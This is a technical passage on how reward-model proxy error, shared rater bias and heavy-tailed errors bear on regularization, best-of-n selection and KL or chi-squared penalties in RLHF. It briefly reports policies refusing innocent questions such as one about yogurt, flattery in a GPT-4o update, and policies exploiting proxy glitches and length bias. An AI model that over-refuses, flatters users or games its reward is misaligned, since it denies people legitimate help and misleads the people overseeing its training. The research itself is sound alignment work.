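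Coarsening increases the expected error if the suspected bias isn't there. Suppose a developer with 2,500 ratings assumes $\tau^2=0.25$ when the raters have no shared bias. The expected squared error is then 0.049 instead of 0.0099. Assuming a nonexistent bias adds 0.039 to the error, and ignoring a real one adds 0.049, so neither assumption is a safe default. A developer needs some estimate of $\tau^2$, and getting one is a separate problem.

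### Why a fixed discount isn't enough

According to Miller and Dunson, earlier work that raised likelihoods to a power kept the power fixed as $n$ grew. A fixed power produces no floor. With a power of 0.4, the 2,500 biased ratings count as 1,000, which still gives $c=0.98$ and an error of 0.248. That is barely better than the 0.255 from ignoring the bias and well above the achievable 0.206.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves this much more generally. For any range of fixed powers, say from 0.01 to 100, the resulting predictions become indistinguishable as the sample grows, whether or not the model is right. The main condition is that the posterior concentrates around a single best answer. The result also holds for powers that shrink as data accumulate, provided that the power times $n$ still goes to infinity. In a coarsened posterior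 that product levels off at $\alpha$, so the posterior never concentrates and the theorem doesn't apply. To maintain a minimum level of restraint as the dataset grows, the power therefore has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

A fixed power can matter a lot in small samples. McLatchie and colleagues give the example of a coin that has been tossed a few times and landed tails every time. An infinite power eliminates the prior's influence and predicts that every future toss will be tails, which is a worse forecast than any finite power would give.

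### When Bayesian regression gets worse with data

A model can need extra restraint even if the labels have no bias and the correct weights are among those it allows. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) demonstrates this with simulated data. In the main experiment, the outcome depends on four features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the regression may use up to 50 features. The regression wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. The outcome is noisy in about half of the examples, while in the rest every feature and the outcome are exactly zero.

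As the sample grows, the standard posterior moves to models with more features and worse weights, even though the all-zero examples fit the correct weights perfectly. In the longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that until about 100 examples, the squared error was roughly three times what the correct weights would give. The method then recovered slowly, and it took longer when the regression could use 100 features. They suspect that it would never recover with unlimited features, but they haven't proved it.

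The problem arises because a Bayesian forecast is a weighted average over many models, and the posterior concentrates on models whose average assigns high probability to the data. Complex models with bad weights give different predictions at most inputs but nearly the same prediction when every feature is zero. Their average therefore has little uncertainty at zero and more elsewhere. This matches the real pattern of noise better than any single model in the set can, because each model assumes constant noise. The posterior ends up on models that give good probability forecasts together, although each has bad weights.

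Grünwald and van Ommen again propose raising the likelihood to a power, $\eta$, which they call the learning rate. Their SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values, and for each one it goes through the examples in order, predicting each outcome from the examples before it. It scores each prediction by the expected loss of a single model drawn at random from the posterior, because scoring the averaged forecast would let bad models compensate for one another. Then it picks the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss. On one dataset of 100 points, it chose about 0.4. In ridge regression, raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ is the same as dividing the total penalty by $\eta$, so a value of 0.4 would make the penalty 2.5 times as large.

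In their experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong and about as well when it was right. On the same data, empirical Bayes, which picks the penalty that makes the observed data most probable, applied far too little restraint. Leave-one-out cross-validation also failed when it scored probability forecasts, but worked when it scored squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen", but cite a follow-up study in which De Heide found the same overfitting in data on temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London.

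The experiments show that a wrong assumption about noise can make the textbook penalty much too small at ordinary sample sizes. They don't establish a lasting floor on the per-sample penalty, which can still fall toward zero when the total penalty is divided by a constant. With a finite number of features, standard Bayes also eventually recovers. These results don't contradict the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues, which assumes a concentrated posterior, because the posterior here isn't concentrated until the sample is very large.

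A wrong assumption about noise can also make the penalty too large. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) discusses the finding that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a sharpened posterior, which corresponds to a power above 1. One explanation is that people who build datasets tend to curate them. If they keep mostly clear-cut examples, each label is less noisy than the model assumes and deserves more weight. The paper argues that curation is only a partial explanation.

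Choosing the power well doesn't always compensate for a wrong model. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways of choosing it from data, including SafeBayes. They judged each method mainly by whether its intervals contained the best-fitting value as often as they should. In some simulations all four worked, and in others the model was too wrong for any of them to work. In large samples, a fixed power changes the posterior's width but hardly moves its center. If biased raters have put that center at $\theta+b$, a wider interval reflects the uncertainty better but still has the wrong midpoint.

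### Errors with a direction

The derivation of the floor assumed that the shared error $b$ has nothing to do with the true difference $\theta$. Many errors do. Raters who avoid the ends of a five-point scale, for example, will understate large differences. Let $\kappa$ be the covariance between $b$ and $\theta$. With unlimited ratings, the best $c$ is the covariance of $\theta$ with the average rating, divided by the variance of the average rating:

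$$c^* \to \frac{s^2+\kappa}{s^2+2\kappa+\tau^2}, \qquad \lambda^* \to \frac{\tau^2+\kappa}{s^2+\kappa}$$

This assumes that $s^2+\kappa$ is positive, meaning that better responses do tend to get higher ratings. If $\kappa=0$, the limit of the penalty is the floor $\tau^2/s^2$. Other values of $\kappa$ can put it above that floor, at zero, or below zero. With $s^2=1$:

| What unlimited ratings converge to | Best $c$ | Per-sample penalty |
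|---|---|---|
| The true difference plus an unrelated error of variance 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Twice the true difference | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half the true difference | 2 | −0.5 |
| The average true difference among similar responses | 1 | 0 |

When ratings show half the true difference, the developer should double them once there are enough to average out the noise, which means a penalty of −0.5. With $n$ ratings, the best penalty is $2\sigma^2/(ns^2)-\tfrac12$, which is 1.5 at 25 ratings, zero at 100 and −0.48 at 2,500. With few ratings, the developer needs more restraint than if the ratings were accurate, because a halved difference is harder to tell from noise. Beyond 100 ratings, any positive penalty makes the estimate worse than no penalty would.

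Patil and colleagues prove that ridge regression behaves the same way. In one of their examples, with two training examples per feature and very little noise, the true weights at test time are twice the weights that generated the training data. The best penalty is negative, which can't happen with more examples than features if the test data resemble the training data. Their theorem for this case requires low noise and test weights that point in roughly the same direction as the training weights but are larger. Most software packages accept only positive penalties, so a developer using one could do no better than a penalty of zero.

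A change in the inputs alone may not affect the best penalty. If the true weights have no preferred direction and stay the same, the signal-to-noise formula still holds, so the best penalty keeps falling in proportion to $1/n$, with no floor. Patil and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore tune the penalty by cross-validation on data like the training set and still get the right value for the shifted test set.

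This convenience disappears if the weights do favor some directions. Patil and colleagues give an example with 1.5 features per training example and little noise. The best penalty is positive when the test data resemble the training data, but negative once the inputs shift toward directions where the signal is strong. They also fitted ridge regression to images of handwritten digits to predict each digit's numerical value, then removed some digits from the test set only. The best penalty was 1.03 with every digit present, 0.48 without the 4s, 0.00 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. This is probably because the remaining digits lay further from the average, so shrinking the predictions did more harm.

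The last row of the table describes capacity error. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish between two responses, one slightly better than average and one much better. With unlimited labels and squared-error training, it gives both the average of their scores. That score is too high for the first response and too low for the second, but shrinking it toward zero would only increase the total error. Regression theory similarly treats whatever part of the outcome the features can't capture. Patil and colleagues don't assume that the true relationship is linear, and they include whatever a linear model misses in the noise variance $\sigma^2$. A larger $\sigma^2$ raises the best penalty at any given sample size, but its effect still shrinks as $1/n$.

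For responses like those in the training data, capacity error sets no lower limit on the fitting penalty, but label error does when its direction is unknown, as when raters reward length whether or not the longer answer is better. If raters understate true differences enough that $\kappa$ is below $-\tau^2$, the best penalty is negative.

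## Can the proxy's own data reveal how much restraint to keep?

When raters share a bias, the best per-sample penalty never falls below a floor that depends on $\tau^2$, the variance of that bias. A developer therefore needs some estimate of $\tau^2$ to set the penalty. Cross-validation can't provide one if the held-out labels come from the same raters as the training labels.

### What cross-validation tunes

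Suppose people rate many responses $n$ times each, and the developer keeps one further rating of each response for testing. The training average $\bar x$ is $\theta+b$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$. The held-out rating is $\theta+b$, with the same $b$, plus fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The developer tries different values of $c$ and keeps the one that brings $c\,\bar x$ closest to the held-out ratings. The expected squared gap is

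$$(1-c)^2(s^2+\tau^2) \;+\; c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \;+\; \sigma^2$$

In the formula for the true error, $\tau^2$ was added to the noise, which made it a reason to shrink. Here it is added to $s^2$, as if the raters' bias were a real difference between responses. The penalty that minimizes the gap is

$$\lambda_{\text{cv}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(s^2+\tau^2)}$$

This goes to zero as $n$ grows, just as the best penalty does when there is no label error. It is even slightly lower, because the bias makes responses look more different than they are. With $s^2=1$, $\sigma^2=25$ and $\tau^2=0.25$ as before:

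| Ratings $n$ | Penalty from cross-validation | Best penalty | Held-out error, minus $\sigma^2$ | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.208 | 0.375 |
| 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 0.010 | 0.256 |

Increasing the number of ratings from 100 to 2,500 cuts the error the developer can see by a factor of 21, but the true error by only about a third.

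A cleverer method of validation wouldn't help. If everything is normally distributed, these ratings look exactly like ratings from unbiased people judging responses whose true differences have variance 1.25, so nothing computed from the ratings alone can distinguish the two cases. But with unlimited ratings, the best penalty is 0.25 if the raters are biased and zero if they aren't.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove the same for pairwise comparisons. They study language models that act as judges, many of which prefer elaborate answers. A natural fix is to add that preference to the Bradley-Terry formula:

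$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+\gamma(x_a-x_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped function, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the judge's preference for elaboration. Raising $\theta$ by some amount for every elaborate answer and lowering $\gamma$ by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the model fits the comparisons equally well whether elaborate answers are better or the judge merely likes them. In 48 sets of real judgments, Xu and colleagues changed $\gamma$, refitted the $\theta$s and found no loss of fit, and the result was the same with 26 times as many comparisons.

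A "debiased" score from such data therefore depends on what the developer assumed beforehand. If longer answers really are better, correcting for length makes the score worse. On a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored, the method found a 0.43 share of the best summaries with the length correction, down from 0.52 without it.

Capacity error is different because it does show up in held-out loss. With squared error, the expected loss on a fresh label is

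$$\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r_{\text{lab}})^2\big]$$

The second term contains the sampling error and the capacity error, but the true reward $r$ doesn't appear anywhere. If more data stops helping and a larger reward model then does better on the same held-out labels, the smaller one had capacity error. Such comparisons can't reveal label error, because copying the raters' preference for length more closely improves the larger model's held-out score.

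### Large samples that are worth little

In the worked example, even unlimited biased ratings are worth only $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 100$ unbiased ones. Survey statisticians call this equivalent number the effective sample size. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) defines it as the size of a simple random sample whose mean would have the same mean squared error as the mean of the non-random sample.

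The calculation rests on an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. For a sample of $n$ people from a population of $N$,

$$\text{sample mean} - \text{population mean} \;=\; \rho \times \sigma_Y \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person ends up in the sample. A simple random sample of size $m$ has a mean squared error of about $\sigma_Y^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of the right-hand side gives an effective sample size of about $n/\big((N-n)\rho^2\big)$. When $N$ is in the hundreds of millions, a tiny $\rho$ is enough to ruin a large sample. Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't help, because $\rho$ then grows about as fast as the square root shrinks.

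*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) applied this to two surveys in India. Between 16 May and 18 September 2021, both surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One recruited respondents through Facebook and the other by telephone from a designed sample. Yang and colleagues compared the survey results with the government's vaccination records.

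| | Facebook survey | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondents per week | 25,000 | 2,700 |
| Average estimate of uptake | 71.4% | 48.9% |
| Average official uptake | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Average error, percentage points | 36.8 | 14.3 |
| Median effective sample size | 2 | 9 |

A simple random sample of 25,000 answers would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. A larger sample can produce a narrower interval around a worse answer, which Meng calls the big data paradox. The median $\rho$ in the Facebook survey was only 0.004. Even after weighting, 74% of its respondents had a college education, compared with 13% of adults in the census.

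The telephone survey did better because of whom it reached, not because it was small, and an effective sample size of 9 is still very poor. The Facebook survey was far more useful for measuring change. Its median effective sample size for the week-to-week rise in vaccination was 1,922, because much the same error affected both weeks and canceled out. Preference comparisons have a similar advantage, since anything that raises both responses' scores equally cancels out, but a preference for longer responses doesn't cancel out when one response is longer than the other.

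### Low test error doesn't guarantee a good policy

Even if the developer could measure the reward model's error against the true reward and found it to be very small on average, that wouldn't settle how much restraint the policy needs. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the reference policy is a kind of gibberish that should score 0 but gets a 1, and every other score is correct. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but a policy that produces only this gibberish gets the highest possible proxy score and a true reward of 0.

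Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general limit. They measure regret, which is how far a policy's expected true reward falls short of that of a good comparison policy. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. Let $C$ be the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of how many times more likely each response is under that policy than under the reference policy. Then for any method of choosing responses, there is a case with regret of at least

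$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The method can use the reference policy and the reward model but has no other access to the true reward. The theorem requires $C$ to be at least 16 and describes the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better. With $\varepsilon^2=0.01$ and $C=100$, the worst-case regret is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Restraint limits the damage, but choosing the right amount requires knowing the same unknown quantities. For best-of-$n$, Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so a larger $n$ eventually does harm. They also cite an earlier proof that a KL-penalized policy can miss the best achievable guarantee at every $\beta$. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large probability ratios much more heavily, achieves that guarantee,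 but the right strength for it is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$. The error $\varepsilon^2$ is measured against the true reward, so it includes label error, which the developer can't measure with the proxy's held-out labels.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar formula by another route. Let $r$ now stand for the correlation between proxy and true reward across what the reference policy does. If $r$ is positive and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never would, they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Maximizing this bound means penalizing the square root of the chi-squared divergence with strength

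$$\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. In the worked example with unlimited ratings, $r^2 = 1/1.25 = 0.8$, so the penalty should be about 0.45 standard deviations. A developer who took the raters' consensus for the truth would compute an $r$ of 1 and a penalty of zero.

A proxy can correlate well with the true reward under the reference policy and still lead to disastrous results when optimized. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, average speed was a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove roughly as people do. When they optimized it without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved faster, but the true reward, based on total commute time, was about 25 times worse than under the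 original policy.

Experiments with reward models also suggest that test accuracy is a weak guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and the performance of the policy optimized against it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that top-scoring ones often failed to improve a policy when the reward model and the policy had started from different language models.

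### How many trusted labels does it take?

The missing information has to come from outside the proxy's data. One source is a small set of trusted labels from people or tests that the developer believes don't share the raters' bias. For example, an expert with time to check each answer could provide them.

Suppose the proxy average for each response is precise, and experts rate $m$ of the responses $k$ times each, with noise of variance $v$ per rating. The difference between the proxy average and the expert average has variance $\tau^2+v/k$. The developer can estimate $v$ from how much expert ratings of the same response vary, and then subtract $v/k$. If the errors are normally distributed and $k$ isn't very small, the standard error of the resulting estimate of $\tau^2$ is about

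$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\left(\tau^2+\frac{v}{k}\right)$$

If experts are as noisy as ordinary raters ($v=25$), 100 expert ratings on each of 32 responses, or 3,200 trusted ratings in total, give a standard error of 0.125, half the true $\tau^2$. Using those 3,200 ratings on 3,200 different responses gives a standard error of 0.63, which is too large to be useful. If experts are careful ($v=1$), about 140 ratings, four on each of 35 responses, are enough for a standard error similar to the first.

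An estimate this rough is still useful. With unlimited proxy ratings, a developer who estimates $\tau^2$ as 0.125 or 0.375 when it is actually 0.25 gets a true error of about 0.21. The best achievable is 0.20, and ignoring the bias gives 0.25.

The developer can also estimate the shrinkage factor $c^*$ without estimating $\tau^2$, by fitting a straight line that predicts the trusted rating from the proxy average. The line's slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the proxy average, which equals $c^*$. This also works when the raters' error depends on the true difference, and it needs only one trusted rating per response. When $v=25$ and $c^*=0.8$, the estimate from 3,200 trusted ratings has a standard error of about 0.08.

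### Combining trusted labels with proxy scores

For restraint on the policy, a more direct approach is to train several policies with different limits and estimate the average true reward of each. Trusted labels alone give a noisy estimate, and proxy scores alone give a biased one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine them, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added an adjustable weight $w$:

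$$\text{estimate} = \bar t + w\,\big(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{trusted}}\big)$$

Here $\bar t$ is the average trusted label, $\bar f_{\text{trusted}}$ is the average proxy score on those same responses, and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the average proxy score on a much larger set of responses from the same policy. Suppose experts rate 200 responses at 0.60 on average, and the average proxy score is 0.72 on those 200 and 0.70 on 20,000 others. The proxy scores are about 0.12 too high, but they also show that the 200 responses were slightly better than usual. With $w=1$, the estimate is 0.58.

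For any fixed $w$, the proxy's bias cancels because it affects both averages equally. Setting $w = 0$ ignores the proxy. When proxy scores are plentiful, noise is lowest when $w$ equals the covariance of trusted labels and proxy scores divided by the variance of the proxy scores, which is the same slope that gave $c^*$.

The number of trusted labels this saves depends on $R^2$, the squared correlation between the trusted labels and the proxy scores. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the rule of thumb that the number needed falls by a fraction $R^2$. In the worked example with careful experts, $R^2$ is 0.4, so the developer needs about 40% fewer trusted labels.

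The saving is limited, however many proxy scores there are. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of trusted labels by more than a factor of $1/(1-R^2)$. This factor is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Even high agreement doesn't remove the need for checking, because a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still put a model's average score up to 15 points too high or too low.

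With very few trusted labels, using the proxy can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate $w$ from those same labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data and $m$ trusted labels, the tuned estimate beats trusted labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{m-2}$. With 27 labels, the correlation must be above 0.2.

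*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction calibrated on one model's responses may not hold equally well for a different model. A developer comparing a lightly restrained policy with a cautious one therefore needs trusted labels for responses from both, especially the lightly restrained one, which produces more responses that the proxy's training data barely cover.

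### Other outside evidence

Measuring disagreement between proxies costs less than paying for expert time. If two groups of raters have independent biases, each with variance $\tau^2$, the difference between their averages has variance $2\tau^2$ once the noise has averaged out, so halving that variance gives $\tau^2$. But disagreement reveals only the errors that the proxies don't share. If $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and half of it comes from a shared preference for length, this method gives 0.125.

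*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a case where a second proxy exposed a fault. Policies trained to put heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another reward model, not used in training, penalized them. The disagreement showed that at least one of the models was wrong, but a person had to judge the refusals to tell which.

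Changing what the raters compare can also help. Xu and colleagues had judges compare terse and elaborate versions of the same content. Both versions share one $\theta$, which cancels, so the comparison measures the taste for elaboration directly. The data from this design did contain information about $\gamma$, and larger sets contained more. But this design also relies on outside knowledge that the added words contribute nothing of value.

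Deployment can also provide evidence, if developers measure outcomes that users want rather than another proxy. Thumbs-up clicks are poor evidence, since they may have helped cause the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

All of these sources can have errors. India's official vaccination counts were imperfect, so Yang and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming errors of 5% or 10%. If trusted labels have a bias unrelated to the raters' bias, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is too high and the developer restrains the fit too much. If they share the raters' bias, the shared part cancels when the two sets of labels are compared, so the estimate is too low and the developer restrains the fit too little. This second mistake is easy to make when a stronger language model supplies the trusted labels. In Nectar, a dataset that Xu and colleagues also tested, GPT-4's rankings serve as the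 ground truth. Correcting for length lowered agreement with those rankings, but Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 itself rewards detail.

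## When does proxy error call for weaker optimization?

The floor $\tau^2/s^2$ applies when the goal is to estimate how good a response is. A policy only has to choose good responses, and an inflated score can still lead to the right choice. In the worked example with unlimited ratings, multiplying every average rating by 0.8 gives the most accurate estimates, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-$n$ picks the same response. The right amount of shrinkage for an estimate therefore doesn't determine how hard to optimize.

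### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 candidate responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The true values are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, and each score adds an independent normal error with variance $e$. The scores then have variance $1+e$. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is $3.24\sqrt{1+e}$. On average, only a fraction $1/(1+e)$ of a score is true value, which gives

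$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value of the winner}] = \frac{3.24\sqrt{1+e}}{1+e} = \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+e}}$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves the general version, which replaces 3.24 with the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. In the worked example, $e$ is 1.25 with 25 ratings per response and 0.25 with unlimited ratings.

| Error variance $e$ | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Winner's score, best of 1,000 |
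|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.16 | 4.86 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 2.24 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Error makes the selection less effective, but considering more candidates always raises the expected true value. The best amount of restraint is therefore none, however few ratings there are. More ratings still help because they make each selection better. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) uses a similar model to work out how much an organization gains by measuring its options more precisely.

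With $e=1.25$, the winner's score is still misleading: it is 4.86, more than twice the true value of 2.16. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the optimizer's curse, and treats choosing the best option and estimating its value as separate goals that need different corrections. A developer should shrink the winner's score when deciding whether it is good enough to release, but doesn't need to when only choosing the best of the 1,000.

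A KL-penalized policy behaves the same way. It multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, which is $\exp(r/\beta)$ times $\exp(\text{error}/\beta)$. If the error is independent of $r$, the second factor has no effect on how $r$ is distributed. With the normal distributions above, the expected true reward rises by $1/\beta$ and the KL divergence is $(1+e)/(2\beta^2)$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence,

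$$\text{true gain} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+e}}\; d$$

This is a straight line. Error lowers its slope from 1.41 without error to 0.94 at $e=1.25$, but the slope stays positive, so loosening the penalty always helps.

### When shrinking changes the choice

Shrinkage does affect the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one response scores 3 with error variance 2, and another scores 2 with error variance 0.25. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimates are $3/3=1.0$ and $2/1.25=1.6$, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts by experiment, applies this kind of correction. It pulls noisy measurements most of the way to the overall average and leaves precise ones almost unchanged.

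*Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a real example from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% of schools in the state, four times as many as their numbers would predict. An average over few pupils varies more, so small schools are more likely to have extreme scores. Picking schools by raw score therefore selects too many small ones. Shrinking the scores toward the average, with noisier scores shrunk more, corrects this.

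Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning gives a proxy that needs no restraint at all. Let $D$ be everything the developer knows, and let the proxy score be the expected true reward given that knowledge, $\hat r(y)=\mathbb{E}[r(y)\mid D]$. For any policy $\pi$ chosen using only $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\Big|\,D\Big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y)$$

The policy with the highest expected proxy score then also has the highest expected true reward. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) illustrates the principle with a simulation of 10,000 experiments. Among the experiments that passed a significance test, the raw estimates were too high on average, but Bayesian estimates with the correct prior were not.

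Such a proxy already does what a penalty would otherwise do, because it keeps the score of a response unlike anything in the data close to what the developer would have guessed without data. Ordinary reward models can instead give an unfamiliar response a very high score that no evidence supports, because training finds a single set of weights that fits the comparisons.

### Errors that optimization finds

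Gao and colleagues point out that if the proxy's error were independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. The gold score eventually fell in their experiments, so there must have been some other kind of error. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Rare errors can make true reward fall. For example, suppose one response in 1,000 contains a glitch, such as an odd string of tokens, that adds 10 points to its proxy score without changing its true value. The error variance is about 0.1. The table compares best-of-$n$ under this proxy and under one with normal errors of the same variance.

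| Candidates $n$ | True value, normal errors | True value, rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.67 | 1.50 |

With few candidates, glitches hardly matter because they rarely appear. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has a glitch, in which case a glitched response wins. The developer does best with about 150 candidates. True value rises slightly again at 10,000 only because there are about ten glitched responses and the proxy picks the best of them.

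Errors can also grow steadily as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers for which longer was better. The model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, so a strongly optimized policy writes answers that are far too long. Moderate optimization still helps, because longer answers are better near the reference policy.

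Leaving a feature out of the proxy does damage when that feature competes with one the proxy includes. Suppose an answer has room for 300 words, and its usefulness is the square root of the number of words of explanation plus the square root of the number of words of warnings. The proxy counts only explanation. Moving from 100 to 150 words of explanation raises usefulness from 24.1 to 24.5, but using all 300 words for explanation lowers it to 17.3. If warnings took no space away from explanation, leaving them out of the proxy would cause no such loss.

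A proxy may also reward something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Reference probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy and true acceptability is 0.88, because C is rare and the proxy correctly scores A above B. But the proxy gives its highest score to C, the worst output. Average acceptability is 0.74 under the reference policy. It rises to 0.86 with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.035$, because the policy has mostly dropped B but still rarely produces C. It falls to 0.55 at $\beta=0.005$ and to 0.40 with no penalty.

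### Heavy tails

Each glitch described above adds 10 points. If glitches can be arbitrarily large, a KL penalty may not help. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than $\exp(-ax)$ for every positive $a$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

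The proof uses a policy that makes extreme responses slightly more common. If a set of responses has total probability $q$ and the policy raises this to a small probability $p$, the divergence is about $p\log(p/q)$. Suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x\geq 1$, which gives the errors a standard deviation of about 0.9. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of such responses to one in 100 adds about 15 points to the average score, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Errors above 100,000 are a million times rarer, but raising their share to one response in 10,000 adds the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

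These policies act like the reference policy at least 99% of the time, so the expected true reward barely changes if the true reward is light-tailed. Raising $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem, because the highest achievable value of proxy reward minus $\beta$ times KL is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\hat r/\beta)]$, with the expectation taken under the reference policy. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, this value is infinite at every $\beta$.

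The paper also studies a policy that draws responses at random from those scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. With the errors above and normally distributed true rewards, an error exceeds 20 once in 8,000 responses and a true reward exceeds 20 less than once in $10^{88}$, so a response that scores above 20 almost certainly does so because of its error.

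If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the paper proves that true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. Without independence, true reward can stop growing even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. In the paper's counterexample, true values are standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for responses with true values between −1 and 1, which get normal errors with mean zero. These errors are large enough that almost every response with a very high proxy score comes from this middle group. The paper gives the limiting true reward as zero, but a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middle group.

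Current reward models probably don't have heavy tails. The paper tested Starling 7B, an open reward model, on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting. Including the best sequence in 1% of responses would require about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from errors that depend on the true reward. This evidence covers two reward models and a limited search. A related post, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, argues that heavy tails are much more likely when the reward depends on open-ended, real-world outcomes.

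Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalties that respond to rare responses

The KL divergence is so low in these examples because it depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become. The chi-squared divergence uses that ratio without the logarithm. It is about 100,000 for the policy that produces errors above 1,000 in one response out of 100, and about 10 million for the one that produces errors above 100,000 in one out of 10,000. It rises as the policy relies on rarer responses, instead of falling toward zero as the KL divergence does.

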